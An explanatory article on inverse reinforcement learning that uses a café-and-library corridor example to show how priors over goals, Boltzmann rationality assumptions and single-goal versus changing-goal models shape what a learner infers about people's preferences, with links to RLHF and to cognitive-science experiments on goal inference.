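# Prior assumptions about goals in inverse reinforcement learning: how they help infer what people want, and when they fail

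## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or another machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL instead starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate IRL to the economic idea of revealed preference. They note that IRL can be used to study animal behaviour and to solve engineering tasks for which a good reward function is hard to write by hand.

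Different goals can lead to the same actions, so behaviour alone seldom identifies a single goal. Every inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method therefore makes assumptions about which goals are likely and how goals lead to actions, and its conclusions can depend heavily on these assumptions.

### A person in a corridor

A person stands on the middle square of a corridor of 31 squares, with a café at the west end and a library at the east end. Researchers describe a setting like this as a Markov decision process, which has states (here, the square the person occupies), actions (a step west or east), and rules for how each action changes the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration, or trajectory, is one recorded sequence of states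 and actions.

The last part of the description is the reward function. If a person wants coffee, each step gives a reward of −1 until they reach the café, where the walk ends. If they want a book, the rule is the same but the target is the library. A goal is whatever the agent is trying to bring about. In the corridor it is a single target square, and in general it is a reward function. Some papers call a goal an "intention".

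The café is 15 steps from the middle square, so a coffee drinker who walks straight there collects a total reward of −15. If the first step goes east by mistake, 16 steps remain and the total is −17. These totals are the values of the two actions, where the value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. (Many formulations also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, but that isn't necessary in this example.) Between the two ends of the corridor, stepping towards the goal is always worth 2 more than stepping away from it.

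### From one best answer to a distribution over goals

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their aim was to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They first characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. They then derived three algorithms, two for a learner that knows the whole policy and one for the more realistic case of a learner that has only a finite set of trajectories. In every case many reward functions fit, so they used a heuristic to choose the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from suboptimal ones.

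Taken literally, the requirement of optimal behaviour is a harsh one. One absent-minded step east would rule out the café for good. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement that the agent never errs, and they replaced the single answer with a probability for every candidate. Their method is an application of Bayes' theorem:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

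The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of a goal once the learner has seen the behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The learner computes the right-hand side for each candidate goal, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The right-hand side contains two assumptions. P(goal) is the prior, the probability the learner gives each possible goal before seeing any behaviour. P(behaviour | goal) comes from the behaviour model, the assumed link from goals to actions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on both. The physics of the environment doesn't affect the comparison between goals, because the chance that an attempted step west moves the person west is the same whatever they want, so it cancels when the learner divides by the sum.

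A method can have a prior without stating it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the learner knows the expert's whole policy and that policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards close to zero. Ng and Russell's heuristic was in effect an assumption about what goals tend to look like. A prior is one form of inductive bias, the broader term for anything in a learner that makes it prefer one explanation over another that fits the data equally well.

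### The behaviour model

To calculate the probability of a whole demonstration, Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward (and is not, say, exploring to find out what is in the building) and that its policy stays fixed over time. Under these assumptions, the probability of the recorded actions given a goal is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions.

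For the single actions they used a formula that most of the field shares, under the name Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, goal) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and the parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks them. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the agent always takes the best action, and the formula again requires optimal behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular model of imperfect choice in reward inference.

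*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one derivation of the exponential in the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the learner knows only that the agent's choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best available reward. Of all the distributions over choices that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds the least further structure. A larger margin corresponds to a smaller β. This is a reason to use the formula when the learner knows nothing more about the agent's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that people make mistakes in this pattern, and often they don't.

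### One step, two steps

When β = 1 and the values of the two actions differ by 2, the formula gives the higher-valued action a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. A person who wants the café therefore steps west with probability 0.88, and one who wants the library does so with probability 0.12.

The person takes one step west. If the learner began with an even prior, the posterior for the café is 0.5 × 0.88 divided by (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12), which is 0.88 again. If the learner instead knows that this person rarely drinks coffee and gives the café a prior of 0.1, the same step yields 0.1 × 0.88 divided by (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12), or about 0.45, so the library is still more likely. A second step west raises the café's probability to 0.86.

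| Prior for the café | After 1 step west | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern is easiest to see in odds, the probability of the café divided by the probability of the library. Each step west multiplies the odds by e^(2β) and each step east divides them by the same amount, so in logarithms:

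log odds after = log odds before + 2β × (steps west − steps east)

The prior sets the learner's starting point, and every step of the demonstration then adds evidence. A prior of 0.1 gives starting log-odds of −2.2, which two steps at β = 1 more than offset. So the prior matters most when there is little data, and a long demonstration usually outweighs it.

How fast the evidence accumulates depends on β, which is also an assumption. If the learner assumes the person acts almost at random and sets β = 0.1, a single step west multiplies the odds by only 1.22, and it takes eleven such steps to overturn the same prior of 0.1. A learner can be slow to change its conclusion because its prior is strong or because it assumes a low β, and it is hard to tell which from its conclusions alone.

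Some actions also provide no evidence for one goal over another. Suppose the possible goals include a newspaper kiosk next to the café, at the same end of the corridor. Each step west is equally likely whether the person wants a newspaper or coffee. Fifteen steps will almost rule out the library, but the odds between the café and the kiosk will still be those set by the prior, and more steps west won't change them.

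In the bottom row of the table, the café has a prior of exactly zero, and no number of steps west can raise it, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. A prior of one in a million can still be overcome, since seven steps west are enough to make the café the more probable goal. Few people would assign a zero on purpose, but leaving a goal off the list has the same effect. Suppose the person in the corridor is only stretching their legs, and walks three steps west and three steps east. A learner that considers only the café and the library ends up back at its prior, and nothing in its output suggests that both goals are wrong.

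### Which goal, how many goals, and whose

The priors discussed so far concern what the goal is. A learner that observes several people, or one person on several occasions, also needs a prior over how many goals there are and who has which.

Two people, Ada and Ben, are standing on the middle square. Considered separately, each is equally likely to be going to the café or the library. Ada takes one step west, and Ben has not moved yet. What should the learner now believe about Ben's goal?

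If the learner treats Ada's and Ben's goals as independent, Ada's step doesn't change its estimate for Ben, and the probability that he is going to the café stays at 0.5. If it assumes that they have the same goal, that probability rises to 0.88, as it does for Ada. If it assumes that no two people share a goal, the probability falls to 0.12, and the learner is fairly confident that Ben is going to the library before he has moved. In all three cases, the learner has the same prior over each person's goal and the same evidence.

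Then Ben steps west too. The independent learner now gives a probability of 0.88 that he is going to the café, and the same-goal learner gives 0.98. The learner that forbids shared goals returns to 0.5 for both people, because "Ada café, Ben library" and "Ada library, Ben café" explain the two steps equally well. If Ada and Ben both want coffee and keep walking side by side, it will stay at 0.5 for the whole walk, because it gave the true arrangement a prior of zero.

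Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, built this separation into their model by giving each demonstration its own reward function. The distribution these reward functions come from is unknown, so the learner places a prior on it too and updates that prior as demonstrations arrive. Evidence about what one person wants therefore shifts the expectation about what the next person wants, by an amount that the data can adjust. They write that the form of such a prior captures the modeller's biases about how tasks or experts are related.

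The same question arises for a single person. Suppose somebody walks to the café, buys a coffee and then walks to the library. A reward function that depends only on the person's location cannot explain why they head for the café and then turn away from it. It would also have to depend on whether they already have their coffee. If the walk is split at the café, a single target location is enough to explain each half. Michini and How make this argument in general form in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Algorithms at the time looked for one reward function to explain all the observations, so they had to search through complicated candidates, which took a lot of computation. Much simpler reward functions can explain smaller groups of observations, but this approach requires a further assumption about how readily to split them.

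### Why this matters for AI systems

Whether the inferred goal has to be the true one depends on the learner's purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a system built to imitate someone can work well with a wrong reward function, as long as that function helps it imitate them. But a system built to learn what a person wants and act on it needs the true reward function.

Learning a reward function also lets a system adapt when its environment changes. If builders close the west end of the corridor, a robot that has only learned "walk west" is stuck, but one that has learned that the goal is the café can look for another route. Ramachandran and Amir count this ability to compute a new policy among the advantages of learning a reward function over learning a policy directly. They also proved that the learner need not settle on one goal, since the policy with the smallest expected loss is the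 optimal policy for the posterior-weighted average of the candidate reward functions. A wrong prior therefore biases the system's actions, especially early on, when there is little observed behaviour to correct it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) bases a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people value, on this kind of inference. It describes a game in which a human's reward function determines the score of both the human and a robot, and the robot has to learn that function as it plays. People also give the robot evidence in ways other than demonstrating a task. Jeon and colleagues treat even switching a robot off as a choice between off and on, from which the robot can infer that what it was about to do had a low reward.

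Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same formula to train language models. Annotators compare two answers, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) says the standard assumption is that an annotator prefers the first answer with probability logistic(β × difference in reward). With β = 1 and a difference of 2, that probability is 0.88, the same as for a step in the corridor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual version of the model implicitly fixes β at 1. It is also common to fit one reward function, with one β, to everybody's comparisons, which settles the question about Ada and Ben by assuming that all annotators have the same goal and pursue it equally reliably.

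## Why behaviour alone does not settle the goal

Even if a learner watched the person in the corridor long enough to know the exact probability of a step west from every square, it couldn't work out what the person wants without a further assumption. If it knows how the person turns goals into actions, many reward functions still fit the behaviour, though the differences between them often don't matter. If it doesn't know how rational the person is, every reward function fits.

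### Different rewards, same behaviour

The simplest case is a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every action is then equally good, so every policy is optimal, including walking straight to the café. A learner that looks only for a reward function under which the person's behaviour is optimal can therefore return all zeros.

Under Boltzmann rationality, zero reward is a poor explanation of the walk. With zero reward, the formula gives each step a probability of 0.5, so fifteen steps west in a row have a probability of about 0.00003. Under the café reward with β = 1, the same walk has a probability of about 0.15.

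Potential shaping is harder to get rid of. It turns one reward function, R₁, into another:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the state before action a, and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In the corridor it is 1, so later rewards count in full. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that R₁ and R₂ always have the same optimal policies.

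The café reward is −1 per step until the person reaches the café. If the potential of each square is 3 times its distance from the café, a step west lowers the potential by 3, so its reward becomes −4, and a step east raises the potential by 3, so its reward becomes +2. The predicted behaviour stays the same, even though the new rewards suggest that the person likes the library end. The walk ends only at the café, so the person has to undo every step east with a step west, and the rewards for the two steps still total −2. From the middle square, a straight walk to the café now totals −60 and a walk with one mistaken first step totals −62. The gap is still 2, so the Boltzmann formula still gives a step west a probability of 0.88. Shaping lowers the value of both actions on a square by the same amount, Φ(s), and the formula depends only on the difference between those values.

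This freedom remains because the reward function has more unknowns than the behaviour can determine. Excluding the café, the corridor has 30 squares with two actions each, so a reward function that scores each action on each square contains 60 numbers. The behaviour supplies only 30, since the probability of a step east is 1 minus the probability of a step west. The 30 missing numbers are the potentials, one per square. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares IRL with the methods economists use for the same problem, describes assumptions that fix one number per state, leaving as many unknown rewards as the policy has free values.

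Another way to remove the ambiguity is to limit what a reward can depend on. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition under which behaviour determines a reward that depends only on the state, up to an added constant. The corridor meets this condition. If the reward depends only on the square, shaping must add the same amount whether the person steps west or east, so the squares on either side of any square must have equal potentials. At the east end, a further step east leaves the person where they are, so the last two squares must also have equal potentials. All the potentials are therefore equal, and without discounting, a constant potential does not change the reward. This result depends on the learner's assumption that the person cares only about which square they are on, and not about which step they take.

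### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which reward functions produce the same behaviour under each of the common behaviour models. Under Boltzmann rationality with a known β, two reward functions lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same, and only the average affects behaviour. The learner can therefore raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another, or give any reward to an outcome that never happens. Skalse and Abate proved the same result for maximum causal entropy, a model in which the agent also gains something from keeping its choices random.

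This ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the learner watched the person, because every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. This guarantee depends on the person making mistakes in the way the model describes. If the person never errs and the learner assumes as much, the learner recovers the best policies but generally not the order of the rest. For example, somebody who always walks straight to the café does not reveal whether one detour near the library would bother them more than two detours near the café, but a few errors in the proportions the model predicts would reveal it.

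A learned reward can become unreliable when a system uses it in a new setting. One reason to learn a reward function was so that a robot could find another way to the café after builders closed the west end. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard behaviour models can guarantee that the learned reward will still work after such a change. Suppose the corridor has a locked door. Nobody has ever gone through it, so any reward for being on the other side fits the data equally well. If somebody unlocks the door, a robot that maximises the learned reward may rush through it or avoid it at all costs, even though nothing in the person's behaviour supports either choice.

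A change in the discount factor can cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot has the shaped café reward, −4 for a step west and +2 for a step east, and multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. It now gets more total reward by collecting the +2s at once and putting off the −4s, so it heads east and stays at the library end. With the original reward, the same robot still goes to the café. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that after any change in the discount factor, however small, the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour include some that are as far apart as the scale allows, except in an environment where actions have no effect. They show the same for changes in the rules of the environment. These are worst cases, and a reward function chosen sensibly from the set may transfer well, but the behaviour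 data doesn't determine that choice.

More varied data can help identify the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that rewards are identifiable up to a constant if the learner sees the agent in two environments whose rules differ enough. Without such data, the learner is left with a set of reward functions that all fit the behaviour. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. The paper proposes choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss across the set. When the required output is itself a reward function, the safest choice by this standard may be one that doesn't fit the behaviour. A Bayesian learner instead spreads its belief over the set. The behaviour doesn't change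 the relative odds of the functions within the set, so those odds still come from the prior, as they did for the café and the newspaper kiosk.

### When the person's rationality is also unknown

All these results assume that the learner knows the behaviour model, but nobody knows the correct model for people. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what a learner can conclude when it must infer both the reward function and the person's way of pursuing it at once.

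"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside the problem of limited data, the paper assumes the learner knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so it can already predict every action the person will take.

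Their opening theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, they use a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. This planner gives the same policy for every reward function, so the behaviour alone rules none of them out.

Suppose the person in the corridor no longer makes mistakes and walks straight to the café from wherever they start. The following four pairs all produce this behaviour.

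| Planner | Reward function | What the person wants | What a robot maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest total reward | −1 per step until the café | To reach the café soon | Take them to the café |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest total reward | +1 per step until the café | To stay out of the café | Keep them out of the café |
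| Indifferent: always steps west, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing | Anything, since all outcomes are equal |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for a step west, 0 for a step east | To step west | Keep them stepping west |

Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. In the anti-rational pair, −p with −R, the two negations cancel, so the behaviour is the same as that of p with R, in this corridor and in every other building. Watching the person in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping, but it can't distinguish these two pairs.

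A robot that acts on the wrong pair can do a lot of damage. Suppose that under R the café is worth 1 to the person, the library −1 and the middle square 0, and that the robot decides where the person ends up. If it can't tell R from −R, taking them to either the café or the library might lose 2 compared with the best choice. Leaving them in the middle loses 1 under either reward. No option guarantees a loss smaller than 1, which is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this result from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who proved it for systems that receive a corrupted reward signal.

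### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

No-free-lunch theorems like this one treat all hypotheses alike, so a learner can usually avoid their conclusions by preferring simple hypotheses. One might hope that this preference would favour "wants coffee and walks there" over "hates coffee and gets everything backwards".

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. The usual simplicity prior halves an object's probability for each extra bit in that program.

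1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it with one short instruction: apply p to R. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it with a few short instructions. For the indifferent pair, store the policy as the planner and add a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that pays 1 whenever an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and add a planner that picks the largest immediate reward.
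3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible account of a person and its exact opposite have nearly the same complexity.

They also considered some obvious repairs. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy it stores. Capping the complexity of the reward function alone, or of the planner alone, doesn't help either, since an empty reward is as simple as a reward function gets and a greedy planner is about as simple as a planner gets. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes the pairs in the table, but it still allows mixtures, such as an indifferent planner on half of the squares and a greedy one on the other half.

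### How much of this is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann prove outright that any reward function fits any policy, but their claims about simplicity depend on a condition on the programming language. Program length varies with the language, and somebody could invent one in which the true account of human behaviour has the code "0" and every other pair is enormously long. A simplicity prior would find the right answer in that language. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, which they define as those where the conversions in the argument add at most c bits. The proof is then very short, and the argument depends mainly on the claim that ordinary languages qualify. This is easy to believe, since picking the largest of several numbers takes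 a short loop and a minus sign takes one character.

Two pairs count as comparable if their lengths differ by no more than c bits. If c is 10, a prior that halves with every bit can still make one pair about 1,000 times more probable than the other, and the theorem doesn't determine which. So a simplicity prior might happen to assign a higher probability to the sensible account of a person than to its negation, but this would be because of how somebody designed the programming language, which has nothing to do with the person.

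Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is a good deal more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main reason is that a sensible pair contains a great deal of detail about mistakes. In an experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A degenerate pair has no such detail, because in the indifferent and greedy pairs the person never makes a mistake. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, both across and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them. And nobody has found a simple rule for extracting a person's wants from their behaviour, despite several thousand years of trying.

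This part of the case is weaker. It shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than the shortest description of the behaviour, and human behaviour is complex too. In the corridor, "always step west" is shorter than any explanation involving coffee. But if the learner watched the same person all over a city, with thousands of streets and road closures, "takes the shortest route to the nearest café" would be much shorter than a list of every turn. If human behaviour is like that, the shortest program for it may already contain something like a planner and a goal, and the sensible pair could be among the simplest. Whether it is depends on how brains produce behaviour, which these arguments don't settle.

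Even then, a degenerate pair can use the whole of the same short program as its planner and add an empty reward, which takes only a few more symbols. The negated pair also remains a candidate. Simplicity therefore still gives no dependable reason to choose a person's goals over the opposite goals.

### Assumptions that can settle it

People also have to infer one another's goals from behaviour, and they seem to manage. When a friend misses a train, they say that he wanted to catch it but misread the timetable, and others who saw it mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A designer can build such assumptions into a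 learner.

A few assumptions are enough to rule out the three odd pairs in the table above. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-rational pair, and assuming that they usually want something rules out the indifferent one. Neither assumption rules out the greedy pair, because its planner is perfectly competent and its reward isn't empty. That requires an assumption about the content of goals, for instance that people care more about where they end up than about which way they step. More exact versions of this idea include priors that favour rewards in only a few places, or rewards with a short description. Real behaviour is compatible with many more odd pairs than these three, so a short list of assumptions may not be enough outside a corridor.

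Some normative assumptions are easy to miss because they are so familiar. The RLHF formula multiplies β by a difference in reward, so flipping the signs of both β and the reward leaves every probability the same. Requiring β to be positive therefore assumes that annotators tend to choose what they like.

One could also try to infer the goal by looking inside the agent, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below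 it. But that works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

Supervision is a more practical approach. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns how rewards lead to behaviour from cases in which the rewards are known. Suppose the person in the corridor announces where they are going on a hundred mornings. The learner can see how they walk when they want coffee or a book, including any habitual wrong turns, and use this to interpret a silent walk the next morning. This replaces a guess about the planner with evidence, but it still assumes that the announcements are true. Speaking is also behaviour, and a thoroughly anti-rational person who wanted coffee would announce that they were going to the library. The method also assumes that the person turns goals into steps in the same way on silent mornings.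 Both are modest assumptions about most people, and far easier to accept than a complete theory of human error.

Another reply is that people are rational enough that the difficulty doesn't matter in practice. A theorem by Skalse and Abate partly supports this. Suppose a person takes every available action at least occasionally and, in every state, takes the best action more often than any other. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will then infer a reward function with the correct optimal policies, even if the person's mistakes follow a quite different pattern. So the learner doesn't need an exact model of the person's errors, but it does need to know the rules of the environment and the person's discount factor, and it may still rank the suboptimal policies incorrectly.

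The condition also excludes the most worrying cases. Suppose someone means to go to the library but, on most days, gives in to the smell of coffee and turns west. Their most frequent action isn't the one they consider best, so the learner will infer, with growing confidence, that they wanted coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that revealed preference in economics is often a good enough approximation, but they point out that failing to reach a goal doesn't show that the person wanted to fail. The assumption that people are "roughly rational" is normative like the others, and fairly strong, because it fixes the planner almost completely before any data arrive.

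A learner that infers goals from behaviour therefore needs some substantive assumption about people, which neither more data nor a general preference for simpler explanations can replace. Which assumptions to make, and how to find out when they are wrong, are still open questions. Armstrong and Mindermann's framework already makes one easily overlooked assumption, that each person can be described as one planner with one reward function.

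## Assuming one goal behind one behaviour

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that a single fixed goal explains all of an observed behaviour. This assumption is a prior, though researchers rarely write it down as a probability. In the corridor, it allows a person to want either the café or the library for the whole walk, and it assigns zero probability to the person wanting one and then the other.

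### Why it helps

A single step is weak evidence, but the single-goal prior lets a learner combine the evidence from many steps. The probability of a walk is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and under this prior every factor depends on the same goal. Suppose the person in the corridor is distracted, so that β is 0.5 and about one step in four goes the wrong way. After one step west, the learner gives the café a probability of only 0.73. After ten steps, seven west and three east, the odds are about 55 to 1 for the café, a probability of 0.98. If the goal at each step were independent of the others, the learner would have to infer each goal from a single step, and its estimate at the tenth step would be no more certain than at the first.

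Evidence also multiplies across demonstrations if the goal stays the same. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe tested whether people reason this way in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. Sixteen observers watched animations of a mouse running through a box to a piece of cheese. They had been told that it usually ran there more or less directly. In one condition, all four runs fitted this description. In the other, the mouse ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box and then to the cheese. The first run was identical in both conditions.

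After each run, the observers rated whether the mouse would take a direct path from a new starting place or go through the middle spot again. At first they favoured the direct path in both conditions. In the second condition, their average confidence in the detour rose with every run. A model with one fixed goal for all four runs reproduced this gradual shift, although Baker and colleagues had to fit two extra numbers to convert its odds into ratings.

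The assumption also keeps the computation manageable. In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues proved that when a person may pursue several goals at once and each action can depend on all of them, finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The problem remains NP-hard even if each goal has only two possible values and the learner sees only one action, but it becomes tractable when the number of simultaneous goals is small. Tractability doesn't require assuming exactly one goal for a whole sequence of actions, because they also showed that inference stays tractable when the goal can change from step to step or when there are subgoals on the way.

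### A walk that doubles back

Suppose the person takes six steps west from the middle square, then turns round and walks the 21 steps to the library. With β = 1, the first six steps raise the odds for the café to about 163,000 to 1. A single-goal learner gives old and new steps equal weight, so it takes six steps east to bring the odds back to even. By the time the person reaches the library, the learner assigns a probability close to 1 to the library having been the goal all along, even while the person was walking away from it. If the person set out for coffee and then changed their mind, the learner's early inference was correct, and the later steps have replaced it with a wrong one.

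The learner must therefore treat the six steps west as mistakes. With β = 1, six mistakes in a row have a probability of about 3 in a million. A learner that estimates β from the walk will lower it to about 0.63, the value that best fits six wrong steps out of 27. Each further step then multiplies the odds by 3.5 instead of 7.4. The false assumption about the person's goal makes the learner overestimate how careless they are, so it will learn more slowly from everything else they do.

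### Other explanations for the same walk

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts from a similar puzzle. A woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and be starting the next. The paper turns each explanation into a prior over goals and compares the resulting inferences with people's judgements. Every version of the model uses Boltzmann rationality, with a penalty for each move until the agent reaches its goal.

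The first version, the single-goal prior, can adjust only β, so it has to treat every departure from the shortest path as noise.

The second lets the goal change during the walk. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, give the formula for an earlier form of this prior, with k possible goals and a probability γ of changing goal at each step:

P(next goal = i | present goal = j) = 1 − γ if i = j, and γ / (k − 1) otherwise

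Before each new step, the learner moves a little probability from every goal to the others, then updates on the step, so older evidence gradually counts for less. When γ = 0, this reduces to the single-goal prior. When γ = (k − 1)/k, the next goal is equally likely to be any of the k goals, whatever the current goal is, so earlier steps provide no information about it. The 2009 study puts this limit at γ = 1, which follows if γ is the chance of drawing a new goal from the whole list, including the old one.

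At that limit, the changing-goal prior reduces to the heuristic that a person wants whatever they have just moved towards. Psychologists had proposed similar rules based on motion cues. Baker and colleagues included the heuristic to test whether the direction of the latest move is enough to explain people's judgements.

The table shows the probability each version assigns to the café for the walk that doubles back, with β = 1 and two possible goals. The changing-goal row uses γ = 0.1 in the formula above, and the heuristic row uses γ = 0.5.

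| Assumption | After 6 steps west | Then 1 step east | 2 steps east | 3 steps east | 6 steps east |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Changing goal | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Latest move only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The changing-goal learner needs two steps east to stop favouring the café, and it still becomes more confident than the heuristic while the person keeps going in one direction. It can also estimate what the person wanted at an earlier moment by combining evidence from the steps up to that moment and the steps after it. After six steps each way, it gives the café a probability above 0.99 at the third step west and about 0.02 at the last step east. The single-goal learner has to give the café the same probability, 0.50, at every moment of the walk.

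The third version allows a subgoal, a place the person means to pass through on the way to their final goal. The parameter κ is the prior probability that the goal includes a subgoal. In the 2007 paper, Baker and colleagues spread this probability evenly over the possible subgoals, so each one has a low prior. With κ = 0.1 and 31 squares in the corridor, the prior odds of "the library, by way of that square" to "the library, directly" are about 1 to 279.

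At β = 1, each square of detour multiplies those odds by 7.4, because under the direct explanation one more step must be a mistake. A one-square detour is still probably a mistake. At three squares the odds slightly favour the stop, and at six squares they are nearly 600 to 1. A one-square detour to the same place on three different mornings has the same effect as a single three-square detour, provided the goal was the same each morning. So the subgoal prior still assumes one fixed goal, but allows that goal to have two parts.

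### Three experiments in a maze

Baker and colleagues compared the four versions in three experiments with members of MIT's subject pool. They showed participants a dot moving through a simple maze and told them it was an intelligent alien. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and the participants' average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers used cross-validation so that a version would not do better merely because it had more parameters to fit.

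| What participants judged | One fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoals | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, during the action | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The goal at an earlier moment, looking back | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Which path the alien would take next time | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 animations of an alien moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall partly divided the maze, and in some versions it had a gap. Each animation stopped before the alien reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

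All four versions made similar predictions for most animations, but they differed in mazes where the alien walked round a wall that had a gap in it. An alien heading for B would have gone through the gap, so the long way round suggested A. After the alien passed the wall, its next moves fitted A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The latest-move heuristic missed this because it doesn't use the earlier part of the path. In some animations, the alien then took a clear step towards B, and participants switched to B at once. The single-goal prior still favoured A, and the subgoal prior shifted only weakly towards B. Only the changing-goal prior matched participants' judgements both before and after that step.

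The best-fitting values of β show the same error as in the corridor. The single-goal prior matched people best at β = 0.5, while the other versions did so at 2 or 2.5. The lower value implies a much more erratic alien, which was the only way to explain the detours with a single goal.

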